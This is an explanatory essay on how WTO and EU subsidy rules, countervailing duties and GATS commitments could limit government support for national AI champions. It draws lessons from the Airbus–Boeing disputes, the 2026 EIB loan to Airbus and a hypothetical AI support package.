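# How Trade Subsidy Law Could Constrain State Backing of National AI Champions

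## The rules, who can enforce them, and a sample support package

Trade subsidy law consists of the international and national rules that limit how governments may support firms that compete with foreign ones. Its core is the Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (SCM Agreement), a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty in force since 1995. Its negotiators were thinking of aircraft and farm goods, but the rules now matter for artificial intelligence because many states want a national champion, a firm that a government backs to have a leading domestic company in a strategic industry. These states offer loans, share purchases, computing time, contracts and tax relief, often hoping to have a domestic developer of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Fetzer, Martinez and Zhangyue (2026) counted the aims in the industrial-policy documents of the G7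 countries and China in *Running up that hill*, and found frontier technology and AI mentioned most often.

### Why states subsidise and why other states object

The textbook reason for a subsidy is that a firm doesn't capture all the value it creates. An engineer learns something at one company and takes it to the next, or a cluster of firms builds up a pool of skilled workers that all of them can hire from. No single firm collects those gains, so each invests less than would be good for the country, and a subsidy can make up the difference. Bown (2024), in *Modern Industrial Policy and the World Trade Organization*, adds two conditions: the industry must eventually survive without help, and its later gains must exceed the cost of that help. Recent studies have found industries that grew quickly with state support, such as Romanian software after tax breaks for its workers in 2001, but few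 of these studies check whether the gains exceeded the cost.

Governments also use subsidies to shift profits from foreign firms to domestic ones. *Strategic Trade Policy* (2008) explains how this can work in markets where only a few firms in the world can survive and each therefore earns more than it would in a crowded market. Textbook slides from Pearson (2015) give the standard example, in which Airbus and Boeing are each deciding whether to build an aircraft and the market has room for only one. Without help, whichever firm comes second stays out. A European subsidy of 25 makes it worthwhile for Airbus to build whatever Boeing does. Boeing expects this and stays out, so Airbus earns 125, made up of the subsidy and 100 from having the market to itself. Frontier AI is similar in that developers bear very large costs before they sell anything. But several of them already sell competing models,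 so a subsidy is less likely to leave one firm with the market to itself.

In the aircraft example, the United States loses what Europe gains, and it can answer with a subsidy of its own. Both firms then build for a market that has room for only one, and taxpayers on both sides cover the losses. Neither government wants to stop alone, because the other's firm would take the market. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each side's best choice, made separately, leaves both worse off than if they had agreed to hold back. That is the main economic argument for subsidy limits, and Bown describes the WTO as a device for reaching such an agreement. Fetzer and co-authors also worry about smaller and poorer countries, which cannot afford to enter the subsidy race.

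Support keeps growing nonetheless. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has counted more than 52,000 industrial policy measures in 75 countries since 2009, and puts last year's total at 2.5 times the pre-pandemic average. *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively* (2026), by IMF economists, calls on governments to cooperate to reduce the risk of subsidy races and retaliation.

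Governments seem likely to give up only modest gains by holding back. One IMF analysis associates direct subsidies with about 0.5% more value added in the favoured industry after three years, in a sample where the average industry grew by 6.5% a year. Exports seem to respond more. Slides from the IMF (2026) link one additional policy measure to a 5.6% rise in a product's export competitiveness four years later, and to a 9% rise where the product was already competitive. These are statistical associations, and the two studies measure different things. Still, if support most helps the exports of products that already sell well abroad, its effects are largest in markets where foreign rivals will notice.

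The case against strict limits starts from the same spillovers. WTO rules reach only a subsidy that is specific, meaning limited in law or in fact to certain firms, industries or regions. Spillovers often arise in one industry, so the subsidy best targeted at them may also be the most open to challenge. Bown warns that governments that fear a subsidy complaint may turn to tariffs or export restrictions, which can do more damage and face weaker rules. Some subsidies are also too small. Bown argues, for example, that governments spent far too little on COVID-19 vaccine capacity in 2020 and 2021.

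The SCM Agreement once made some room for this through a category of permitted subsidies, which included aid for up to 75% of the cost of industrial research. Rubini recounts in *The Concept Design of International Rules on State Intervention in the Economy* that this category expired at the end of 1999 because WTO members could not agree to keep it, and that the subsidy rules now contain no express protection for support that serves a public goal. AI safety research would be a natural candidate for such protection, since much of the benefit goes to people other than the firm that does the work. The economist Paul Krugman argued in *Is Free Trade Passé?* that intervention can sometimes serve the national interest but free trade remains a reasonable rule of thumb, and that still seems about right.

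### Which rules exist and who may use them

The SCM Agreement covers trade in goods, and only governments can bring a case under it. Under Article 1, reproduced in the WTO's *Multilateral Agreements On Trade In Goods*, a subsidy normally needs two elements. The first is a financial contribution, in which a government transfers money or risk, waives revenue, or supplies or buys certain things. The second is a benefit, meaning that the recipient gets better terms than the market would have offered. If the subsidy is also specific, the agreement's limits apply to it.

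The burden of proof and the remedy depend on whether the subsidy is prohibited or actionable. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) calls these "red light" and "yellow light" subsidies. A subsidy is prohibited if a government makes it conditional on exporting or on using domestic rather than imported goods. The complaining government does not have to prove harm, and if it wins, the panel (the group of experts that first decides a WTO dispute) tells the other side to withdraw the subsidy without delay. Any other specific subsidy is actionable, which means a government may grant it, but another WTO member can complain if it can prove harm to its interests. The long dispute over Airbus and Boeing concerned a type of harm called serious prejudice, which includes lost sales and displaced exports. A government that loses such a case must either withdraw the subsidy or remove its harmful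 effects.

The line between prohibited and actionable subsidies can look arbitrary to an economist. A government may not pay a carmaker on condition that it uses local steel. But Bown notes that the government can achieve much the same result by subsidising local steel production directly, and that subsidy is only actionable.

Actionable subsidies are also much harder to challenge in practice. By May 2023, according to Rubini, governments had filed 136 complaints under the SCM Agreement. Only 32 concerned domestic subsidies, and fewer than five claims against actionable subsidies had succeeded. He blames the high standard of proof. Fetzer and colleagues offer a more political explanation, that no major economy wants to start challenging the others because all of them grant similar support.

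Countervailing duties are the second route, and private firms have a larger role in it. A countervailing duty is an extra import duty that offsets a foreign subsidy on the imported product. The importing country imposes it under its own law, within limits set by the SCM Agreement, and needs no WTO ruling first. According to the International Trade Administration's *WTO Subsidies Agreement*, a guide for American companies, domestic producers usually petition their government, officials investigate, and the duty follows if they find both a subsidy and injury to the domestic industry.

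A US countervailing duty helps an American producer against subsidised imports into the United States, but does nothing for the sales that producer loses in Brazil. World trade rules had no good remedy for losses in third countries until 1995, when the serious prejudice rules filled that gap. A government may pursue a WTO case and a countervailing duty at the same time, but it can use only one form of relief for the effects in its own market.

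The European Union has two subsidy controls of its own, and the European Commission enforces both. The first covers state aid, which is support from EU member states to firms and generally needs the Commission's approval. The second, the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, lets the Commission act against non-EU subsidies that distort the EU market, and it extends to services and takeovers. Competitors can bring concerns to the Commission under either regime, so these controls are more accessible to rival firms than the WTO is. Rubini finds the main principles of the EU approach in several of the EU's newer trade agreements, including subsidy definitions that cover services as well as goods.

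Services have their own WTO treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), and again only governments can enforce it. It has no equivalent of the SCM Agreement's bans and remedies, which is a serious gap when a firm sells AI over the internet. A complaint has to rest mainly on what the subsidising country has promised for that sector. For example, if a government has promised to subsidise any supplier of health services in its territory but pays only local ones, a foreign supplier's government could object.

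### No lawsuits by firms, and no refund of past money

A firm cannot sue at the WTO. The International Trade Administration's *WTO Dispute Settlement Understanding* says American exporters must work through their own government, which may decline to bring a case or prefer to negotiate privately. If the government sues and wins, the loser can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

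A WTO ruling also does not normally order anyone to pay back past subsidies in cash. The preferred remedy under the WTO's dispute rules is withdrawal of the offending measure. Compensation is a temporary substitute, usually in the form of lower tariffs. The last resort is countermeasures, meaning retaliation that the WTO authorises against a member that has not complied. These remedies apply only to the future, so a rival that lost sales five years ago gets nothing for those losses.

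One well-known exception involved an A$30 million grant from Australia to Howe, a maker of car leather, which a WTO panel found to be a prohibited export subsidy. Australia then had Howe return A$8.065 million and lent its parent company A$13.65 million. In January 2000 a panel held that "withdraw the subsidy" meant repayment in full, without interest, though neither side had argued for that. The money was to go back to the Australian government, not to Howe's competitors.

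Even this ruling did not produce a full refund. Under the *Automotive Leather Subsidies Understanding* (Trade Compliance Center), which the two governments signed that June, Howe was to repay A$600,000 a year for twelve years, or A$7.2 million. Australia also cut tariffs on goods ranging from outboard motors to ski equipment. Goh and Ziegler (2003) reported in *Retrospective Remedies in the WTO after Automotive Leather* that later panels had not followed the ruling, and they quoted Canada's prediction that members would treat it as "a one-time aberration".

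Governments do occasionally agree to cash payments. The United States paid Brazil $147.3 million a year for several years in a dispute over cotton subsidies, and in return avoided higher tariffs on its exports. Bown knows of only a handful of such deals.

### The sample package

Suppose that a government wants a national champion in AI and settles on one firm. The firm sells access to its AI models online. It also exports servers built around its own chips, with €1 billion of server sales a year. The government offers it five measures, all invented:

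| | Measure | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loan | €2 billion for ten years at 3%, which the firm repays only from sales of its next model. A private lender would ask 11%. |
| 2 | Share purchase | €1 billion for new shares at €100 each. Private investors have just paid €80. |
| 3 | Computing time | €500 million of time on a state supercomputer, free of charge. |
| 4 | Contract | €300 million for AI services to ministries. |
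| 5 | Chip bonus | €200 million if the firm's data centre uses only domestically made chips. |

Payments depend on independent safety tests before each model release. The package is therefore safety-conditioned support, which is public support that a government pays only if the recipient meets stated AI safety requirements.

The face value is €4 billion, four times the firm's yearly server sales. That is not the size of the subsidy, since the firm may repay the loan and the ministries receive services for their money. Whether a foreign government or competitor could do anything about the package depends on five questions, best taken in this order:

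1. Do the rules reach the support, given that the firm sells both goods and services?
2. Is each measure a subsidy, with a financial contribution, a benefit and a specific recipient?
3. Does any condition make a measure prohibited outright, and does an exception excuse it?
4. If the measure is only actionable, does it harm a foreign competitor?
5. Which remedy is available, and who can ask for it?

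## What the Airbus and Boeing cases decided and what changed afterwards

The fullest test of subsidy law against national champions is a pair of WTO cases over Airbus and Boeing. A 1992 agreement between the United States and Europe had allowed limited public support for large aircraft. By the early 2000s Airbus was delivering more large aircraft than Boeing. On 6 October 2004 the US government withdrew from the agreement and filed a WTO complaint, DS316, against the EU, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. The EU responded with a complaint about US support for Boeing and refiled it on 27 June 2005 as DS353.

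The United States mainly challenged launch aid, the government loans that Airbus uses to develop an aircraft and repays through a levy on each sale. If the aircraft sells badly, Airbus may never owe the full amount, so the governments carry a risk that a bank would charge a high price to take. The complaint also covered share purchases, factory sites, research grants and loans from the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending arm. Washington alleged "more than 300 separate instances of subsidization" over almost forty years, according to Lester (2011), in *The WTO EC*.

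American support for Boeing was less visible. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *World Trade Organization announces decision in DS 353 dispute* (2012) lists ten categories of support in the EU's complaint. The largest was research money from NASA and the Pentagon for work that Boeing could later use in its airliners. The EU also challenged tax breaks from states and cities, above all Washington State, and a federal tax break for exporters.

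### What the WTO found

Each side won the main part of its case. In DS316 the panel found in 2010 that launch aid for every Airbus airliner up to the A380 was a subsidy and had caused Boeing to lose sales. The Appellate Body upheld the main finding in 2011, along with findings on some share purchases and infrastructure. It removed research grants from the list of measures that had harmed Boeing, for lack of proof, and overturned a finding that some A380 loans were banned export subsidies. The panel had also found that earlier EIB loans to Airbus were subsidies but not specific ones, a point that has become important again in 2026.

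The adjudicators never calculated a total for European support, and the $18 billion that American officials cite is their own figure. In DS353, by contrast, the EU alleged $19.1 billion of subsidies to Boeing between 1989 and 2006, and the panel found at least $5.3 billion, including about $2.6 billion in NASA research support and $2.2 billion from the tax break for exporters. In 2012 the Appellate Body upheld the central finding, that NASA and Pentagon research money had helped Boeing launch the 787 and so take sales from Airbus.

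| | DS316 (Airbus) | DS353 (Boeing) |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 6 October 2004 | 27 June 2005 |
| Panel report | 30 June 2010 | 31 March 2011 |
| Appellate Body report | 18 May 2011 | 12 March 2012 |
| Panel report on compliance | 22 September 2016 | 9 June 2017 |
| Appeal on compliance | 15 May 2018 | 28 March 2019 |
| Yearly retaliation first requested | $7–10 billion | $12 billion |
| Yearly retaliation authorised | $7.50 billion, October 2019 | $3.99 billion, October 2020 |

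### The compliance rounds

Each government had to comply with the rulings, and each soon announced that it had. The EU did so in December 2011 with a list of 36 steps. The compliance panel took almost five years to report, and it found that most of the steps weren't new actions. Many only recorded that Airbus had repaid a loan or that an old subsidy had ended.

During the original case, the four governments had also agreed to lend Airbus money for a new aircraft, the A350. The compliance panel found that these loans too were subsidies. On appeal, the Appellate Body accepted that the EU had no duty to withdraw subsidies that had already expired, which removed much of the older launch aid from the case. According to ADS's *WTO reports on EU compliance in commercial aircraft dispute*, this left harm to Boeing in the markets for twin-aisle jets, such as the 777 and 787, and very large aircraft,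 such as the 747.

The EU changed its loans again in 2018 and again claimed compliance. A panel rejected that claim in the WTO's *European Communities and Certain Member States* (2019), dated 2 December. The EU appealed four days later, and within a week the Appellate Body had too few members to hear appeals. The appeal remains undecided.

The United States came closer to complying than the European Union did. It told the WTO in September 2012 that it had complied. Six and a half years later, the Appellate Body linked only one American measure to continuing lost sales, a reduced rate of Washington State's business tax for aircraft makers that was worth roughly $100 million a year to Boeing.

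### Tariffs on cheese, wheat and whisky

On 2 October 2019 a WTO arbitrator set the ceiling for American retaliation at $7,496.623 million a year. The sum is based on the harm the subsidies did between December 2011 and 2013, according to the official text in Scoop's *Arbitrator issues decision in Airbus subsidy dispute*. WTO members authorised the retaliation on 14 October, and four days later the United States put a 10% tariff on European aircraft and 25% on goods such as cheese, wine and whisky. The ceiling applies to the value of the trade that the tariffs cover, so even a 25% tariff on all of it would have raised less than $1.9 billion a year.

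A year later, on 26 October 2020, WTO members authorised the EU to retaliate, according to *Trade dispute DS353* (2022), a British government notice. In November the EU put tariffs on American aircraft and on products such as spirits, tobacco and wheat. A tax break of about $100 million a year had given the EU the right to retaliate against nearly $4 billion of trade a year, because the arbitrator counted the value of the aircraft orders that Airbus had lost, and a small subsidy can decide who wins a very large order.

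The retaliatory tariffs fell mostly on businesses that had nothing to do with aircraft. This was deliberate, since a distiller who loses customers over someone else's subsidy has good reason to complain to the government. As a result, the subsidized firm may suffer little harm itself.

### What each side changed and what it kept

The changes came late, when tariffs were in force or imminent. In March 2020, with Boeing's support, Washington State repealed its reduced aerospace tax rate, effective 1 April. It kept other aerospace tax breaks, and the same act allows a lower rate to return if the US and the EU settle. In July 2020, France and Spain agreed with Airbus to raise the cost of their A350 loans to what the WTO's adjudicators had treated as a market rate. The US government said this was not enough and kept its tariffs. The EU went ahead with retaliation despite Washington State's repeal.

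No government ended an aircraft programme because of the rulings. The A350 and the 787 are still in production, and NASA still pays for aeronautics research. Airbus stopped making the A380 because airlines had stopped ordering it.

In March 2021, soon after Joe Biden became president, the United States and the EU suspended their tariffs for four months. On 15 June they agreed to a five-year suspension and stated a shared intent that financing for large aircraft should be on market terms (USTR, 2021). Britain, by then outside the EU, reached its own understanding with Washington two days later. The American suspension began on 4 July for British goods and on 11 July for EU goods, according to USTR's *Suspension of Action* (2021). No party withdrew its complaints or gave up the right to retaliate. Blenkinsop recalls that the governments expected to resolve the dispute within five years and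 to act together against China's state-backed investment in aircraft.

### The Airbus loan of 2026

The dispute remained unresolved, and a month before the five years ran out Euronews (2026) reported that nobody had announced an extension. The EU then acted unilaterally. The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1549 de la Comisión* (2026), adopted on 6 July, keeps the EU's aircraft tariffs suspended from 11 July with no end date. The Commission reasoned that the United States had not brought back its own tariffs and that nothing of substance had changed in the dispute. It kept the right to review the decision. Britain confirmed the next day, in its *Notice on the cooperative framework for Large Civil Aircraft* (2026), that its arrangement with Washington continued.

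The American position is less clear. Hepher and Shepardson report in *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus* that in late July Washington had still not formally announced an extension of the truce, although people close to the matter thought both sides had shelved the dispute. President Trump had meanwhile opened another route on 9 July by accepting a finding that aircraft imports threaten national security. Thomson Reuters notes that he ordered negotiations instead of tariffs, with a report due within 180 days, or by early January 2027.

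On 29 June, a week before the Commission adopted its extension, the EIB announced a €3 billion loan to Airbus, the largest corporate loan in its history, and signed the first €1 billion. The money is for research in civil aviation, security and defence through 2030. An earlier €500 million contract had brought the bank's total support for Airbus since 2011 to €1.3 billion (CAPA, *Airbus and EIB sign EUR1bn loan as part of EUR3bn funding package*, 2026). The EIB's president, Nadia Calviño, said that approval within six months showed Europe could move fast "to support its champions" (Shelton, *EIB announces largest-ever loan*, 2026), a phrase American trade lawyers will probably note.

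In July Boeing wrote to the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, asking him to demand a "full accounting of the terms of this loan". It pointed out that Airbus had spoken of developing a new aircraft around 2030, when the money runs out. On 26 October Greer said publicly that his office still had no details, and warned that the loan might violate the 2021 deal.

The EU replied the next day. In Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026), a spokesperson says the loan is "fully in line" with the 2021 deal and "not launch aid for a specific new aircraft program", and promises Washington the necessary information. The EIB calls it a normal interest-bearing loan. Gao's *空客获30亿欧元贷款惹怒美方* (2026) quotes Airbus's finance chief as saying the company got the loan entirely on market terms, with long maturities and flexible conditions.

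The defence that the loan is on market terms would settle the matter if true, because a loan at the price a private bank would charge gives Airbus no advantage. But that depends on the interest rate, the security and the repayment conditions, none of which the EU had given Greer's office by late October. Private lenders also charge extra for long maturities and flexible conditions. The defence that the loan isn't launch aid is weaker. The 2021 promise covers any financing for the development or production of large civil aircraft, so a general research loan could still break it if part of the money goes to airliners and the terms are too generous. This defence does help the EU in one respect, because the DS316 panel held that the earlier EIB loans were not specific, and European sources have already told Reuters that the WTO case cleared similar loans. It is much less certain that the panel's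 reasoning would hold for the bank's largest corporate loan ever, to a single company.

As of late October neither side had reimposed tariffs, and opinions differ on how serious the dispute is. Marc Busch, a trade scholar at Georgetown University, says in *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (Rogelberg, 2026) that "There's no way Europe backs away from this one", and thinks the dispute could threaten the wider trade deal between the two sides. Zhao Yongsheng, an economist in Beijing whom Gao interviewed, sees almost no chance of new retaliatory tariffs. He expects Washington to use the loan as a bargaining chip in negotiating a package that also covers disputes over satellite spectrum and digital rules.

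Zhao's reading seems more likely. Hepher and Shepardson report that the Trump administration is reluctant to use WTO tools because using them would recognise rules the president opposes, and Greer has so far pressed his case through statements and talks. But the old American and EU authorisations to retaliate still exist, so if the truce collapsed, neither side would need to win a new case before bringing its tariffs back.

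### Did the law restrain anyone?

The history supports a bleak view of subsidy law, in which a government determined to have a national champion will fund one, and if it loses at the WTO, the retaliatory tariffs fall on other exporters, such as distillers and cheesemakers. Seventeen years of litigation did not stop any aircraft from being built. European governments granted new launch aid in the middle of the case, and the EU declared itself in compliance on the basis of loans that had expired. Five years after promising market terms, it is lending more to Airbus than ever.

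The terms of the support allow a more generous view. France and Spain repriced their A350 loans, and Washington State gave up a tax break that Boeing had enjoyed for more than a decade. The EU now defends a loan to Airbus by saying that it carries a market price and is not launch aid, which is roughly the language of the rulings it lost. Only the labels may have changed. But if the terms turn out to be what Airbus says they are, European taxpayers are getting a proper return on money that would once have been lent cheaply, which is most of what the rules require.

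The law also capped retaliation. The United States waited fifteen years for authorisation and received a sum near the bottom of the range it had first requested. The EU got a third of what it had wanted. By comparison, the package the EU prepared in 2025 against President Trump's general tariffs, with no WTO ruling behind it, would cover more than $100 billion of American goods, according to Rogelberg. The Commission has separately suspended that package, which is unrelated to the aircraft dispute.

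On balance, the evidence better fits a modest version of the generous view, that the cases discouraged state support without preventing it. Much of that effect came from the tariffs, since the decisive concessions came in 2020 and not after the rulings of 2011 and 2012. It probably also depended on the parties, because the United States and the EU are allies of similar economic weight, and each had a case against the other and exports to lose. A small country with a good legal claim against either of them could have threatened far less retaliation. Nobody knows how much more the governments would have spent without the cases, which is the figure needed to measure their effect.

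### How far the comparison with AI holds

As with frontier AI, most of the cost of a new airliner comes before the first sale. The cost exceeds $10 billion, which few firms can afford. Both industries also have military customers, so governments have a reason beyond profit to support them and are more willing to lose a trade case over that support. The EIB's loan covers both airliners and defence systems, and a state loan to an AI developer could easily cover both civilian and military work.

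The largest difference between aircraft and AI is speed. An airliner stays on sale for decades, so the 777 was still competing for orders when the WTO authorised tariffs, but a frontier model can be out of date within a year. The sample loan of €2 billion is the measure most like launch aid, because the firm repays it only from sales of its next model. If a rival's government complained on the day of the loan and the case followed the Airbus timetable, the first Appellate Body ruling would come in the seventh year of the ten-year loan, and the tariffs would come five years after the loan had ended. Aircraft are an extreme example, and simpler disputes move much faster. But the free computing time in the sample package would be used up within a year or two, and after that there would be nothing left for a ruling to reprice.

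The speed matters less for support that outlives any one model. A state-funded data centre or a block of shares can help a firm through several generations of models, much as a factory site in Hamburg or Toulouse helped Airbus through several aircraft.

AI is also sold differently from aircraft. An aircraft crosses a border as a physical product, and airlines buy it in large, well-documented orders, so the adjudicators could examine why Boeing or Airbus had lost a particular sale. An AI developer mostly sells access over the internet, to many customers who may use several models at once. Airbus and Boeing also had few other competitors, so an order that one of them lost usually went to the other. A customer who leaves one AI developer has several others to choose from, so it is harder to tell which developer lost a sale because of a subsidy.

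The source of the money may matter most. Launch aid covered a large part of the cost and risk of developing an Airbus, so the adjudicators could conclude that Airbus could not have launched the same aircraft at the same time without it. The leading AI developers have raised most of their money from private investors, who would probably have paid for the next model anyway. A government that adds a few per cent to such a budget has a good defence. That defence is much weaker if the firm trails the leaders and cannot raise enough privately, as will often be the case when governments back a national champion.

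## Deciding whether the rules reach the support: goods, services and AI

Under WTO law, a server is a good, so the SCM Agreement limits subsidies for it, but online access to an AI model running on that server is a service. Developers of frontier AI earn most of their money from subscriptions and from usage fees paid by other firms, so much of the support they receive falls outside the rules that decided the Airbus and Boeing cases. How much falls outside depends on what else the firm sells and on what its government has promised in the GATS.

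### Why the main subsidy rules concern products

The SCM Agreement's definition of a subsidy does not depend on what the recipient sells, so a cheap state loan to a hotel can fit Article 1 just as one to a steelmaker can. The limit to goods comes later, in the tests for harm. To prove serious prejudice, a government has to compare the subsidised product with a "like product" from its own firms and show, for example, that the subsidised one took sales. Countervailing duties apply only to subsidies on the "manufacture, production or export of any merchandise", and customs officers collect them at the border. An American company that pays a French developer for each query imports no merchandise, so there is no import on which customs can collect a duty.

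Chen (2025), in *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, concludes that the subsidy rules reach only support for physical products and therefore fail to deal with harmful AI subsidies. He also thinks the split between goods and services suits AI badly, because the same technology is used in many industries at once. He is right about support that helps only an online service, but his conclusion is too sweeping for developers that also make hardware or whose models are built into other firms' products.

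### What the services treaty requires

In Article XV of the GATS, members accept that subsidies "may have distortive effects on trade in services" and promise to negotiate rules against those effects. Negotiations began in the mid-1990s but have not yet produced any rules. Members also promised to exchange information about their services subsidies for these negotiations. APEC's *Subsidies in the GATS* (2006) quotes a ministerial declaration from Hong Kong that urged members to speed up this exchange and to discuss a possible working definition of a subsidy. Twenty years later, they still have no such definition. In 2025 the chair of the services talks reported that some members were unsure how to move the wider work forward, according to Third World Network. A government that thinks a services subsidy is hurting it can request consultations under Article XV, but the article only obliges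 the other side to give the request "sympathetic consideration".

Fetzer and colleagues partly blame measurement, because trade statistics capture services poorly and governments often design digital support to be opaque. They also think some of the most powerful countries prefer things this way.

Article XVII has more force. It requires national treatment, so a government must treat foreign services and suppliers no less favourably than its own. The duty applies only in sectors the government has opened in its schedule of commitments, subject to any reservations listed there. Under the WTO's *Guidelines for the Scheduling of Specific Commitments* (2001), Article XVII covers subsidies, so a government that wants to subsidise only domestic firms in an open sector must reserve the right to do so. Under the same guidelines, no government has to subsidise a supplier located in another country.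 The guidelines are not a binding interpretation of the treaty, but the WTO members' services council adopted them, and a panel would probably give them weight.

Suppose a Canadian AI company serves French customers from Toronto. It has no claim to French subsidies, but it may gain one if it opens a subsidiary in Paris. Even a scheme with neutral wording can break the rule if foreign-owned firms find it much harder to qualify. France could comply, however, by letting the subsidiary into the scheme. That would leave the subsidy in place and do nothing about the customers the company was losing in Brazil.

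A second duty, most-favoured-nation treatment, requires a government to treat its trading partners equally, even in sectors it has not opened. A country that gives free computing time to a Canadian developer's local subsidiary should in principle offer the same to an Indian developer's, unless it listed an exemption. This could matter for governments that want to share computing power only with allies.

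### What the United States, the EU and China promised

AI does not appear in these schedules by name. Online access to a model fits most naturally under "computer and related services", a category from a 1991 list that includes data processing. Old categories can cover new technology, as in 2009, when the Appellate Body held that China's promise on distributing sound recordings included music sold over the internet.

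The WTO's *The United States of America Schedule of Specific Commitments* (1994) places no limits on national treatment for computer services, except for airline reservation systems. But a general section covering all sectors removes much of this commitment for subsidies. The United States made no commitment on subsidies for services supplied from abroad. For foreign-owned firms established in the country, it exempted all research and development subsidies and certain programmes, such as small-business loans, from national treatment.

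The EU opened computer services too. Under the WTO's *European Union Schedule of Specific Commitments* (2019), governments may reserve subsidies for companies established in the EU, and the EU made no promise on research and development subsidies. Hungary and Poland made no promise on any subsidies to foreign-owned firms. Another clause allows governments to subsidise services within the public sector. A government might cite it to defend giving away time on a state supercomputer, but a panel might not accept that defence if the time went to a private company selling a commercial product.

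China's schedule, attached to the WTO's *Report of the Working Party on the Accession of China* (2001), opens several software and data-processing services, some of them only to joint ventures. Its subsidy reservation seems narrower than the American and European ones. The version in *Vidauki VII Skrar um serstakar skuldbindingar i thjonustu Kina*, an annex to a later trade agreement published by Iceland's Ministry of Finance, names audio-visual, aviation and medical services, plus any sector opened after China joined the WTO. Computer services were open from the start, so the reservation does not seem to cover them. China's later agreement with Mauritius excludes all subsidies "except those committed by China in its WTO accession", as MCCI's *Schedule of Specific Commitments of the Peoples Republic of China* shows, so China evidently accepts that it made some commitment on subsidies in 2001.

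China is therefore, in principle, the most exposed of the three to a claim by a foreign-owned AI firm on its territory. But few such firms could use the claim, because an AI service in China also needs telecoms and content approvals that foreign developers struggle to get.

The American and European reservations probably cover most support for making new models, since training a frontier model looks like research and development. They cover less of the support for deploying those models. A cheap loan for a data centre that serves paying customers is hard to describe as research, so a government that limited such loans to domestically owned firms would run a real legal risk. The schedules do not define research and development, so a developer that trains and serves models on the same chips could argue over where it ends.

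Newer trade agreements do not reliably fill the gap. For example, the EU's list of services commitments in its agreement with Singapore leaves out subsidies, according to a text from the Austrian Parliament.

### Are downloaded software and model weights goods?

Some developers let customers download a model's weights, the file of numbers it learns in training, and run the model on their own machines. If that file is a good, the SCM Agreement could cover subsidies for developing it. WTO members referred the question to several committees in 1998, and *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) notes that it remains open.

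The case for treating the file as a good is that a customer who downloads weights gets a lasting copy and needs nothing more from the seller. Customs authorities everywhere treat software on a disc as a good, and it seems odd for the same program to stop being one because the buyer downloaded it. India and South Africa have argued along these lines that software, films, music, printed matter and video games are digitised goods. In 2018 Indonesia gave electronically transmitted software its own tariff heading, though it set the duty at zero. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a software download with a permanent licence was a sale of goods, although the case was about the rights of commercial agents.

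The EU takes the opposite view at the WTO, that electronic transmissions can be services under the GATS and so cannot face customs duties. A US federal appeals court was also sceptical in 2015, when it held that the trade commission's power over imported "articles" covered only material things, so the commission could not block digital models of teeth sent from Pakistan. A customer also buys a licence to use a file, which looks more like an intellectual property deal than the purchase of an object. A third group of governments thinks sorting transmissions into goods and services is unworkable and invites protectionism.

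Countervailing duties would also be hard to impose in practice. A duty needs a customs value, a country of origin and a moment of import, and none of these is obvious for a model file copied from a server in a third country. Many developers publish their weights for free, so a rival would have to prove that it lost sales to a product with no price.

The argument that AI models are goods is reasonable for a paid, permanent download but very weak for online access, where the customer never receives the model. A government would be unwise to base a subsidy complaint on it alone. The argument also has a political drawback. The governments keenest to classify downloads as goods have mostly wanted the right to tax them, and if they succeeded, they would also expose their own software industries to the SCM Agreement. India, which funds domestic model developers, would have to weigh this.

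### What the end of the tariff ban changes

From 1998, WTO members regularly renewed a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The promise lapsed in March 2026, when ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, could not agree on how long to extend it. The United States wanted almost five years, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted two. Türkiye later dropped its opposition to a temporary extension, but a General Council meeting in early October ended without a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

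The lapse of the promise on customs duties for electronic transmissions matters less to subsidy law than it might seem, because the promise never limited subsidies. Jose explains that it was also soft law, so no member could enforce it through a WTO case. Members never defined "electronic transmissions", so neither the promise nor its end settles whether a download is a good. WITA's *The WTO Limps Out of MC14* calls the term "deliberately ambiguous".

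The 1998 promise has expired, which removes one legal obstacle to countervailing duties on subsidised software downloads. Trading partners would have cited the promise first against any such duty. A government would still have to show that the download is merchandise and find a way to collect the duty.

Many governments have again promised, in smaller groups, not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. A group of 67 members is putting into force an e-commerce agreement that permanently bans these duties among them, and 23 members made a similar promise to each other from 8 May 2026. Both texts cover the content of a transmission as well as the signal. The 67-member agreement is not yet formally part of WTO law because other members are blocking it. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that at the October meeting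 the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to act as the agreement's depositary, and the EU defended her.

Fetzer and colleagues suggest that duties on digital imports could work as an implicit subsidy to domestic data centres by making foreign services more expensive. But a tariff costs the treasury nothing, so it would not count as a subsidy under the SCM Agreement.

### Where state support for AI goes

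Governments support every stage of AI production, from chip factories to finished robots. Each amount below is as of the date shown. Governments often enlarge, cut or rename these programmes, so the examples show the type and rough size of the support, not totals for late 2026.

| Layer | Examples of state support | Rules that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | United States: $39 billion for grants under a 2022 law, and $8.9 billion for Intel shares (August 2025). China: a state chip fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion (May 2024). Germany: €5 billion for a factory in Dresden (August 2024). Japan: about ¥1.7 trillion for the chipmaker Rapidus (April 2025). | SCM Agreement in full, including countervailing duties |
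| Data centres and power | Virginia: a sales-tax exemption worth $928 million (fiscal year 2023). United Arab Emirates: a planned €30–50 billion investment in a data-centre campus in France (February 2025). | GATS for the computing sold; SCM Agreement only if a product benefits |
| Computing time | Britain: the £225 million Isambard-AI supercomputer (2025). India: a 10,372 crore rupee programme, about $1.25 billion, with computing as its largest item (March 2024). | GATS; SCM Agreement only if a product benefits |
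| Model developers | South Korea: 530 billion won, about $390 million, for five teams building domestic models (August 2025). | GATS for online access; unsettled for paid downloads |
| Robots and other products with AI inside | China: a state-led venture fund meant to raise about 1 trillion yuan for robotics, AI and other technologies (March 2025). Saudi Arabia: a robot factory with the Japanese investor SoftBank, costing up to $150 million (February 2024). | SCM Agreement in full |

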